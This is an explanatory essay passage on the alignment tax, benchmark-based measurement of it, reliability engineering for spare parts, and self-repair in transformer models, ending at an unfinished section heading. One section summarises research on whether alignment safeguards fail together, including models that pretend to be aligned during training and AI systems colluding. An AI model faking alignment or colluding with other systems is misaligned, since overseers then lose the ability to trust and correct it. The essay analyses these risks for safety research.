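# Counting hidden robustness losses in the alignment tax

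## What is the alignment tax, and what does it leave out?

The alignment tax is what a developer gives up in performance, time or money by making an AI model aligned. An aligned model, roughly, does what its developers and users intend and avoids causing harm. The term began in debates about advanced AI that nobody had yet built. Researchers now apply it mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and usually measure the tax as a drop in test scores. Some losses might not lower those scores, such as losing the ability to keep working when part of the model is damaged or altered.

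### How developers train and test a language model

Training happens in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but only continues whatever text it receives. When OpenAI's researchers instructed the base model GPT-3, in French, to write a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more writing instructions instead of a story.

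Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to sample requests. The model learned to imitate these answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the first model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted the first model's parameters to raise the score. Learning from rankings like this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many developers now use a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO),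 which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

Safety training uses the same tools to teach a model to behave safely, but with different data, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. It can be a small part of post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned their models on 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 safety examples, and then on 270,000 preference pairs, including 26,000 about safety. The rest covered areas such as science, chat and following instructions.

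Researchers measure what a model can do with capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored for correct answers. MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice questions from dozens of school and professional subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

### Where the term comes from

Early versions of the idea concerned time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that a careful project takes longer than a careless one, because aligning an advanced AI requires extra code and testing and rules out some of the fastest methods. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the tax broadly as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. It also records a distinction that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew in 2020 between finding ways to pay the tax and reducing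 it. People can persuade developers to pay it or help them coordinate so that they all do, or they can reduce it by improving alignment methods or favouring kinds of AI that are easier to align.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) brought the term to language models and gave it the narrower meaning that most later papers follow, a worry that aligned models "may be weaker than raw or unaligned models". This is quick to test, which probably helps explain why the narrower meaning caught on. Alignment still took the extra resources that the older meaning covered, but for InstructGPT these were small. Ouyang and colleagues report that the final RLHF stage for their largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. They worried more about performance, because if alignment makes a model worse at tasks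 that people care about, people have a reason to use the unaligned one.

Both the name and the meaning have since varied. Many papers on reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, call it the "safety tax". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes in its definition the claim that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance, but the evidence below does not support "inevitably". *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) extends the term to side effects on a model's other values. In its experiments on four models, interventions with similar gains on the intended value could shift the other values in very different patterns, so a score on the intended value alone again missed part of what the training had changed.

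### The usual formula

Most papers compute the tax by subtraction:

alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment tax so that a positive result means a loss in score. *SAVeR²*, by a different team (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), sets negative results to zero, so a model whose score rises has no tax rather than a negative one.

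The score is normally an average, so gains on some benchmarks can hide losses on others. In the SAVeR² experiments, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters averaged 73.35 across five benchmarks before safety training and 73.84 after it. By the formula the tax is zero, even though the model's MMLU score fell from 67.65 to 64.55. Gains in coding and on AIME24, a set of thirty competition mathematics problems, offset that loss. The AIME24 gain, from 66.67 to 70.00, amounts to one more problem solved.

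The choice of benchmarks matters as much. The *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* experiments put two small open models through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on safety data, with these results:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (resisting harmful requests) | 56.59 → 99.87 | 44.83 → 95.53 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.07 → 69.00 | 73.50 → 72.14 |
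| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 67.28 → 43.25 | 64.33 → 51.94 |
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with deliberately altered text) | 46.30 → 34.51 | 77.55 → 66.92 |

MMLU alone would show a tax of one or two points, but the Llama model lost 24 points on IFEval. The AdvGLUE results suggest that the models also became more fragile, since that benchmark tests how well a model handles input that someone has tampered with. They don't establish this, because the comparison includes no matching test on clean text, and a model that has become worse at following instructions may do worse on both.

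Both scores in the formula also come from an undamaged model, with every component in place and every parameter unchanged since training. The formula has no term for what happens if an operator later compresses the model or trains it further, or if one of its components stops contributing.

### What researchers have measured

The first measurements showed little alignment tax. Askell and colleagues did almost no training. They either placed a long prompt of fourteen example conversations before each test or trained the model to behave as though the prompt were there, a technique they called context distillation. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, both methods slightly lowered accuracy at every model size, but changing the question format moved the scores much more. On two coding tests, the prompt lowered the small models' scores and raised those of the two largest,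 which had 13 and 52 billion parameters. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive alignment methods might still reduce performance.

InstructGPT supplied the clearest early example of an alignment tax. SQuADv2 is a reading test on which a model must also recognise questions that the passage does not answer. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model scored 69.75 on it and the version after RLHF scored 51.95. On DROP, which requires simple arithmetic on facts in a passage, the score fell from 35.27 to 27.78. Ouyang and colleagues then mixed some of the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, and the scores rose to 69.93 and 33.34. This removed most of the tax on DROP only when the prompt included worked examples. Without them, the DROP score had fallen from 27.53 to 13.08 and recovered only to 15.23.

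The alignment tax also depends on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's models with RLHF and averaged their scores on seven benchmarks. Small models suffered what they called severe alignment taxes. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the questions came without worked examples and stayed level when they came with them. Bai and colleagues gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models. They added that studying alignment only on small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. That caution also applies to most of the recent work, because academic teams mostly experiment on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

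*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety training makes a reasoning model less accurate. It took s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuned one copy on each of two safety datasets of about 1,000 examples. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short fixed thought and a flat refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning. Before safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful test questions and averaged 63.40% accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Training on DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but it also cut accuracy to 32.49%, below the 40.76% of the ordinary model from which s1.1 was built. Training on SafeChain reduced both by less, to 30.8% harmful answers and 56.31% accuracy.

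Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their results on other models are more mixed. Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of one similar model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, by only about one point. It lowered the score of another, LIMO, by eight points and left it giving slightly more harmful answers than before, so LIMO lost accuracy without becoming safer. They suspect that the DeepSeek model lost less because SafeChain's examples came from a related model and resembled its own way of reasoning. Training on a thousand terse refusals also trains a model to reason only briefly, which could plausibly hurt its mathematics. I would attribute the 31-point loss to a crude method.

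Later methods have reduced the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including one that draws its safety examples from an existing reasoning model and one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. At each training step, SAVeR² compares the parameter change that would improve safety with the one that would improve reasoning, and removes any part of the safety change that conflicts with the reasoning change. The 14-billion-parameter model started with an average score of 73.35. It scored 73.84 after SAVeR², and 68.70 and 64.36 after two rival methods. On the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, SAVeR² lowered the MMLU score from 86.63 to 85.29. But SAVeR² also trains on mathematics and coding problems alongside the safety data, so the change in scores includes any gain from that extra training.

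Tice and colleagues tried to align models during pretraining. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations making up about 1% of the text. Before any post-training, the share of test scenarios in which the model chose the misaligned action fell from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, the models trained with these documents scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven benchmarks than the model trained without them. The team could not afford to repeat the pretraining runs to measure how much scores vary by chance, so some of that gap may be noise.

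### Can the tax be negative?

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay written soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, argues that alignment can make models more capable. Its main example is RLHF. GPT-4 is far more useful than the base model it was built on, and also better aligned. All the leading companies, including some that the essay's writers suspect of caring little about alignment, adopted RLHF because they could not compete without it. If more alignment techniques also made models more capable, companies would not need persuading to adopt them.

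This is hard to dispute as a description of post-training as a whole, and the results of Bai and colleagues for larger models support it. But one commenter on the essay objected that if raters had ignored harmlessness and rewarded only helpfulness, capabilities would probably have improved rather than suffered. The writers replied that refusals explain little of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model. That is probably right, but it doesn't answer the objection, because most of that difference may come from the helpfulness training.

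Comparing the finished model with a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but gets no safety training, would separate the effect of safety training from that of instruction training. Suppose a base model scores 60, the helpful-only version 70, and the finished model 67. The tax is −7 (a gain of 7 points) when measured from the base model, but 3 when measured from the helpful-only model, because safety training lowered the score from 70 to 67. Bai and colleagues did train helpful-only models, and found them much easier to provoke into harmful answers, but the benchmark comparison behind their "alignment bonus" uses the base model as its baseline. InstructGPT did lose points on reading tests, but its training included no separate harmlessness stage, so those losses are weak evidence about the effect of safety training in particular.

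Other commenters argued that alignment still has a cost, even when it raises scores, if a company could gain more capability by spending the same money elsewhere. Alignment research might also make AI more useful on average while a safe advanced system remained harder to build than a dangerous one.

### Two models with the same score

All these disputes concern the size of the difference between two scores. Suppose two models, A and B, started from the same helpful-only model, which scored 82, and then went through different safety training. Both now refuse the same harmful requests and score 80, so the formula gives each a tax of 2.

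Then an engineer makes the same small change to both models, perhaps disabling one component or storing the parameters with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Model A now scores 79 and Model B scores 50. Perhaps A had redundancy, meaning spare parts it didn't need for normal operation, and these took over from the parts the change disturbed. Researchers call this kind of partial recovery self-repair. Perhaps B had lost its spare parts during safety training, while every benchmark score still looked fine.

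B's extra fall is a hidden robustness loss, a fall in performance under stress that doesn't change the ordinary benchmark score. The numbers are invented, and B may not resemble any real model. Does safety training ever produce models like B, and if so, how much should a developer add to the alignment tax to account for the hidden loss?

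## How do engineers decide what a spare part is worth?

Engineers value a spare part by the failures it prevents. They work out how likely the whole system is to fail with and without the spare, multiply the difference by what a failure would cost, and compare the result with the price of the spare. The method comes from reliability engineering, which grew out of trouble with military electronics during and after the Second World War. It is an obvious method to try for valuing the difference between Model A and Model B, which had the same score but unequal spare capacity.

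### Parts in series and parts in parallel

Reliability is the probability that something does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. Changing either the time or the conditions can change that probability. A battery with a reliability of 0.99 over a mild summer might have a reliability of only 0.90 over an arctic winter.

Take a remote weather station that has to send readings all winter. It needs a battery, a radio and a sensor, whose reliabilities over the winter are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Engineers draw such a system as a reliability block diagram, with one block for each part and lines joining them. The system works if a path of working blocks leads from one end of the diagram to the other. The station needs all three parts, so its blocks stand in a single line and any failed block breaks the path. Engineers call this a series system. If the parts fail independently, its reliability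 is the product of theirs:

R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The station's reliability is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.846, so it fails in about 15 winters out of 100, although its worst part fails in only 10. A series of a hundred parts, each with a reliability of 0.99, works only 37% of the time.

Now add a second battery that can power the station alone. The diagram forks at that point, and the path breaks only if both batteries fail. Parts arranged like this are in parallel, and their joint reliability is one minus the product of their failure probabilities:

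R = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Two batteries together have a reliability of 1 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.99. With 0.99 in place of 0.90 in the series formula, the station's reliability rises to 0.931.

Some systems need more than one of their parallel parts to work. If the station had three batteries and needed any two, the battery supply would have a reliability of 0.972, lower than with two batteries when either is enough.

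The parallel formula also holds only if the spare can take over at once. Fairley, Shone and colleagues (2025), in *A Bi-Objective MDP Design approach to redundancy allocation with dynamic maintenance*, distinguish warm standby, in which all the parts run together, from cold standby, in which the spare sits idle until it is switched on. If that switch works nine times in ten, the second battery raises the supply's reliability to 0.981 instead of 0.99. An idle spare also needs testing, because nobody notices a dead one while the first battery works.

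### Where to put the spares

An engineer can improve the station by using better parts or by adding more parts. In reliability allocation, the engineer keeps the number and arrangement of parts fixed and decides how reliable each one must be. The engineer might set a target of 0.97 for the battery and look for a model that meets it. In redundancy allocation, the engineer takes the available parts as they are and decides where to add spares.

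Adding a spare is often cheaper than building a better part. Yeh (2021), in *Novel General Active Reliability Redundancy Allocation Problems and Algorithm*, describes a common test problem in which a designer chooses both the quality and the number of parts, within limits on cost, volume and weight. Under its cost formula, raising a single part's reliability from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies the cost by about 34. Adding an identical spare also achieves 0.99 and multiplies the cost by only 1.6, though it uses four times as much of the volume limit and over twice as much of the weight limit. Researchers use the problem to compare algorithms, so these costs aren't market prices. Fairley and colleagues say more generally that developing better parts is slow and expensive, with diminishing returns.

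The redundancy allocation problem asks which spares buy the most reliability within a budget. For parts in series, with sᵢ spares for part i at a cost of cᵢ each and a total budget of B, it reads:

maximise R = [1 − (1 − p₁)^(1+s₁)] × … × [1 − (1 − pₙ)^(1+sₙ)]

subject to c₁s₁ + … + cₙsₙ ≤ B

Suppose that a spare battery costs 2 units, a spare radio 3 and a spare sensor 1. Bought alone, each would change the station's reliability from 0.846 as follows:

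| Spare | Station's reliability | Gain | Cost | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.931 | 0.085 | 2 | 0.042 |
| Radio | 0.889 | 0.042 | 3 | 0.014 |
| Sensor | 0.855 | 0.008 | 1 | 0.008 |

A natural rule is to buy the spare with the highest gain per unit of cost, recalculate, and repeat until the money runs out. With 5 units, the engineer first buys a battery. That raises a spare radio's gain from 0.042 to 0.047, because a working radio is useless without power. The engineer spends the remaining 3 units on the radio, and the station reaches 0.978. Checking all sixteen affordable combinations confirms that this one is the best.

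The rule can also lead to a poor choice. Suppose a spare battery cost 7 units and the budget was 7. The radio would then offer the higher gain per unit, so the engineer would buy it first and could no longer afford the battery. Following the rule to the end would give a reliability of 0.900, while buying only the battery would give 0.931.

Checking every combination avoids such mistakes but soon becomes impossible. Fifty parts with at most one spare each allow about a thousand trillion combinations. Fairley and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, which means, roughly, that every known method that always finds the best answer can take impractically long when there are many parts. Engineers therefore mostly use search methods that find good answers without guaranteeing the best. Fairley and colleagues tested their own on a version of the problem that includes repairs, and it found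 all the best solutions that an exact method found in 40 of 42 cases.

As a general principle, adding a spare for each part makes a system more reliable than adding a second complete system. For 6 units, the engineer could buy either a spare for each part or a second station. The second station raises the reliability to 0.976, but the three spares raise it to 0.987, which nearly halves the chance of failure. If one of two stations loses its battery and the other loses its radio, neither works, whereas a single station with a spare for each part survives both losses. Modok, Chowdhury and Kundu (2026), in *Active Redundancy Allocation Strategy at Component and System Level*, trace this principle to a landmark result from reliability theory. They add that most of the work extending it assumes that parts fail independently, and that a common shock, such as a change in temperature or voltage,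 can make parts fail together.

### How much one part matters

The gain from a spare depends both on how much the system relies on the part and on how much the spare improves it. Z. W. Birnbaum, writing in the late 1960s, gave engineers a way to measure the reliance separately. The Birnbaum importance of a part is the rate at which the system's reliability changes with that part's reliability. When parts fail independently, it equals a difference between two probabilities, as *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) sets out:

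importance = P(system works, given that the part works) − P(system works, given that the part has failed)

The station cannot work without a battery, so the second probability is zero, and the battery's importance is 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.941. The radio's is 0.891 and the sensor's is 0.855. In a series system the least reliable part always has the highest importance, because a part's importance is the product of the other parts' reliabilities.

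Each gain in the table is the part's importance multiplied by the improvement in reliability that a spare brings. A second battery raises the reliability of the battery supply by 0.09, so the gain is 0.941 × 0.09 = 0.085. A second sensor raises the sensor's reliability by only 0.0099, for a gain of 0.008. The station relies on the two parts almost equally, but a spare battery is worth about ten times as much as a spare sensor because the sensor hardly ever fails.

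A part's Birnbaum importance falls once it has a backup. Adding a second battery lowers the first battery's importance from 0.941 to 0.094. An engineer who switched off each part in turn, without knowing about the second battery, might conclude that the station hardly needs battery power. Low importance can mean that a part does very little or that it has a good backup, and switching off that part alone cannot show which is true. The same ambiguity arises when researchers disable single components of a language model.

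Engineers can measure structural importance even when nobody knows the failure rates, because it depends only on a part's position in the system (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021, *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*). The weather station's three parts occupy equivalent positions, so they have equal structural importance, and this measure gives the engineer no reason to buy the battery first.

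### From reliability to price

To turn a gain in reliability into a price, engineers need to know what a failure costs:

value of a spare = fall in failure probability × loss from a failure

Suppose losing a winter of readings costs 100 units. A spare battery cuts the chance of failure by 0.085, so it is worth about 8.5 units and costs 2. With the battery in place, a spare radio is worth 4.7 and costs 3. A spare sensor would then be worth 0.98, slightly less than its cost of 1. If losing the readings cost 1,000 units, the same sensor would be worth 9.8. The station is identical in both cases, so the value of redundancy depends on how people use a system as well as how it is built.

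The budget itself also has a value. Its shadow price is the improvement in the best achievable result that one more unit of budget would bring. For the station, the best purchases are:

| Budget | Best purchase | Station's reliability | Added by the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 0.846 | |
| 1 | sensor | 0.855 | 0.008 |
| 2 | battery | 0.931 | 0.076 |
| 3 | battery, sensor | 0.940 | 0.009 |
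| 4 | battery, two sensors | 0.940 | under 0.001 |
| 5 | battery, radio | 0.978 | 0.037 |
| 6 | battery, radio, sensor | 0.987 | 0.010 |

At a budget of 5, the shadow price is about 0.010, meaning that one more unit of money would raise reliability by about 0.010. If a failure costs 100 units, that gain is worth slightly less than the unit spent, so the budget is about right.

If engineers could buy fractions of a spare, the shadow price would normally fall smoothly as the budget grew. Here it jumps up and down because spares have to be bought whole. A manager with 3 units might stop there because a fourth adds almost nothing, even though two more would pay for the radio and prevent failures worth 3.7 units. Small trial changes to a budget can therefore be a poor guide to what a larger change would buy.

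### When a part and its spare fail together

All these figures hold only if failures are independent. In a real winter, one very cold night could kill both batteries. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables a part and its backup together.

The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model. It divides a part's failure probability, Q, between failures that strike the part alone, (1 − β)Q, and failures from a shared cause, βQ. When the shared cause strikes, every part in the group fails. A pair therefore fails if the shared cause strikes or if both parts happen to fail separately:

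P(pair fails) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Each battery has a failure probability of 0.10. If a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause, both batteries fail with probability 0.010 + 0.0081, or about 1.8%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. The shared cause lowers the station's reliability with the second battery from 0.931 to 0.923.

That correction is modest, but it grows as engineers add more spares or use better parts, so the parallel formula is most misleading for systems with the lowest predicted failure rates. Three independent batteries would all fail in 0.1% of winters. If a tenth of failures are shared, all three fail in almost 1.1% of winters, and adding more batteries cannot bring the figure below 1%. For the sensor, which fails 1% of the time, the same β makes a pair fail about eleven times as often as the independent formula predicts.

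Nuclear engineers have done much of the work on this problem. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recommends the beta-factor model mainly where data are scarce or a simple approach is enough. The NRC's plant models use a more detailed method, which uses records of past failures to estimate how often a failure affects exactly one part in a group, exactly two, and so on. Plant operators also look for anything the parts share that could make them fail together, such as a manufacturer, environment or maintenance routine.

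Using different designs for a part and its backup reduces the risk that both will fail from the same cause, but doesn't remove it. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, pumps driven by an electric motor and by a turbine both failed because they had similar packing, the material that seals a pump around its shaft. Even with decades of failure records, the nuclear industry has too few cases like this to estimate their probability reliably, so the NRC advises analysts to treat this kind of link as an uncertainty rather than model it explicitly.

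### Programs that share mistakes

A second copy of a program is a poor backup against bugs, since it has the same ones. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming instead. Several teams write the program separately from one specification, all the versions run together, and the system uses the answer most of them give. If the versions fail independently, a majority should very rarely be wrong at once.

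Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed at once on two of those tests. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, calculates that if failures were independent, at least two versions would be expected to fail together on only about 127 tests.

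The students hadn't copied one another, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. Some parts of the problem were hard, and different people got them wrong in similar ways. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles when the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but a computer's limited precision can make them give different answers in borderline cases.

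Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independent model predicts, not that it is useless. In a recent replication, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents from several companies, working in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. On a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, while the independent model predicted 115. Many made the same geometric mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

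Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took majority votes. A single program failed 387 times on average and a group of three only 131 times, so voting removed about two-thirds of the failures. We can calculate from their expected count of 115 that groups of three independent programs would have failed only about 0.3 times on average. Redundancy was still well worth having, but an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of more than 400.

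### Would alignment techniques fail together?

AI companies also rely on redundancy among their safety measures. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both describe their approach as defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one may hold when others fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out how much this depends on the protections failing independently. If ten protections each failed one time in ten and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together one time in ten, and the last nine would add nothing.

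Dung and Mai judged whether each of seven alignment techniques would be vulnerable to seven conditions. One condition is that a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. Another is that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

The cheapest techniques had nearly the same weaknesses. RLHF was vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. Two related techniques were vulnerable to the same five and to collusion between AI systems: RLAIF, in which an AI system gives the feedback according to written principles, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. A developer who combined all three would have much less protection than the number of techniques suggests.

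Other pairs of techniques, such as debate and representation engineering, shared fewer weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and adjust the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The only definite weakness these two share in Dung and Mai's table is that a model may generalise from its alignment training in dangerous ways. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. But the techniques that avoided most of the shared weaknesses also had the highest alignment tax, so choosing techniques that fail independently may mean accepting a higher tax.

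The analysis is exploratory, and its yes-or-no judgements come from argument rather than experiment. For one technique, iterated amplification, the table and the text are inconsistent about whether deception and collusion are weaknesses. Nobody could estimate a β from the analysis. It concerns separate safety techniques and leaves open whether the components inside a single model can stand in for one another.

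### What the method needs

To work out what a spare part is worth, an engineer needs to know what the parts are, how often each one fails, and how much their failures depend on one another. Identifying the parts is easy for the weather station, because it has three with clear boundaries and everyone agrees on what it means for a battery to fail. Makers can measure how often batteries fail by running many of them through many winters. Estimating how much failures depend on one another is difficult even for nuclear plants.

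All of these are harder to determine for a language model. Researchers can divide it into components in several ways, and a component may contribute to one task and not to another. Failure rates depend on what operators do to the model, such as how heavily they compress it, so researchers cannot look them up as they could for batteries, which wear out. Dependence between failures may be the hardest to estimate, because one round of training can change parameters throughout the model and so might weaken a component and its backup together. The standard theory also requires that a working part never makes the system worse, which engineers can normally take for granted with a battery but would have to check in a model.

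More testing helps only up to a point. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argued that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. To show by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait, but the tests would still have to match the conditions of real use. A developer who only wants to know whether a model fails 2% or 20% of the time after a particular kind of damage needs far fewer tests, provided they can say in advance which kinds of damage matter.

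## What is self-repair in a language model?

Self-repair happens when one component of a language model stops working and the others partly restore the model's output. In the hypothetical comparison of two models with the same score, Model A had self-repair and Model B had lost it. Researchers discovered self-repair while trying to work out what each part of a model does. They have since measured it in many models, but they disagree about whether any component takes over from another.

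### The parts of a model

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The model's layers run in sequence, and each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it.

A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. If a text begins "Anna and Tom went home, and Tom gave the keys to", certain heads copy the name Anna to the last token, where the model predicts the next word. The MLP then processes each token separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons.

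After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size (LayerNorm) and converts it into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next token. Raising one token's logit by 1 while the others stay the same multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

Every component adds to the same residual stream, so researchers who hold the rescaling fixed can split a token's logit into each component's contribution. This contribution is the component's direct effect. A component may also affect the model's output indirectly, because later components use what it added to the stream.

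To measure both effects together, researchers ablate the component and run the rest of the model as usual. They can replace the component's output with zeros, with its average or, in resample ablation, with its output on unrelated text.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating a layer of a language model usually lowered the logit of the model's preferred answer by less than the layer's direct effect. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as a sentence that breaks off before naming the sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated its layers one at a time. The smaller drop appeared for most layers and prompts. Ablating a component should lower the logit by at least its direct effect, because the output loses the component's own contribution and later components lose the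 input they used from it.

Later layers had partly compensated for the ablation. For example, when McGrath and colleagues ablated all the attention heads in layer 18, the heads in layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

McGrath and colleagues found a second kind of compensation. Some late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, an effect they called erasure. After an ablation, these layers lowered it less. In the middle of the model, where compensation was strongest, the two kinds together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The share from each kind changed with depth, and when the team ablated the attention heads in layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from MLP layers.

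A toy model in the paper shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose an output y is the sum of a component's signal x and a later component's response:

y = x + response

With erasure, the response is always −x, so y is zero whether or not x is present. With true self-repair, the response is zero until someone removes x, and then it supplies the missing amount. Deleting x leaves y unchanged in both cases, but x contributed something useful only in the self-repair case.

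Self-repair can arise without dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Earlier researchers had found backup heads in GPT-2 and suspected that dropout caused them. If it did, self-repair would be close to a designed feature, because training would have included the kinds of failure it compensates for. But the Chinchilla model also shows self-repair, and it was trained without dropout.

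### Measuring repair one head at a time

McGrath and colleagues had removed whole layers and tested only factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models and used ordinary text of the kind found in pretraining data. They defined self-repair as a difference:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

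Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The odds of the correct token fall by 18%, instead of the 39% they would have fallen without repair.

Each head matters for only a small share of tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers had some self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied enormously from token to token. In Pythia-410M, the same head could get almost no repair on one token and so much on another that the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect gave almost no indication of how much removing the head would hurt performance.

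This makes an average a poor guide to reliability. A backup battery that always restores 60% of the power is very different from one that restores all of it on six days out of ten. Some functions may have no backup. Rushing and Nanda mention, as an anecdotal observation, that two basic types of head didn't seem to benefit from self-repair, those that pick out the previous token and those that continue a repeated pattern.

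### Where the recovery comes from

Rushing and Nanda expected other heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all of the recovery. But part of it came from LayerNorm, which only rescales. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, because components that favour the same token tend to write similar things into it. The divisor shrinks to S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head whose output goes straight to the final LayerNorm:

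change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For example, a head might contribute 0.5 to a token's logit of 10. If removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the rescaling adds 0.20 and the lost contribution subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50, even though no other component behaves differently.

The size of this effect depends on how the head is removed. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resample ablation and on all of them when zeros replaced the head's output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm recovers around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They had to cap each token's result between 0 and 100% to get this figure, and elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.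 They advise reading it as evidence that the effect exists rather than as a precise measurement.

The other mechanism is the erasure that McGrath and colleagues had found, traced to individual neurons. If a head adds 1 logit to the correct token and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response to the head's output, together they add 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the correct token's logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Under the formula, the 0.7 difference counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

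A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens tested. But the important neurons changed with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens, so no single neuron could be called that head's backup.

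### Does anything take over?

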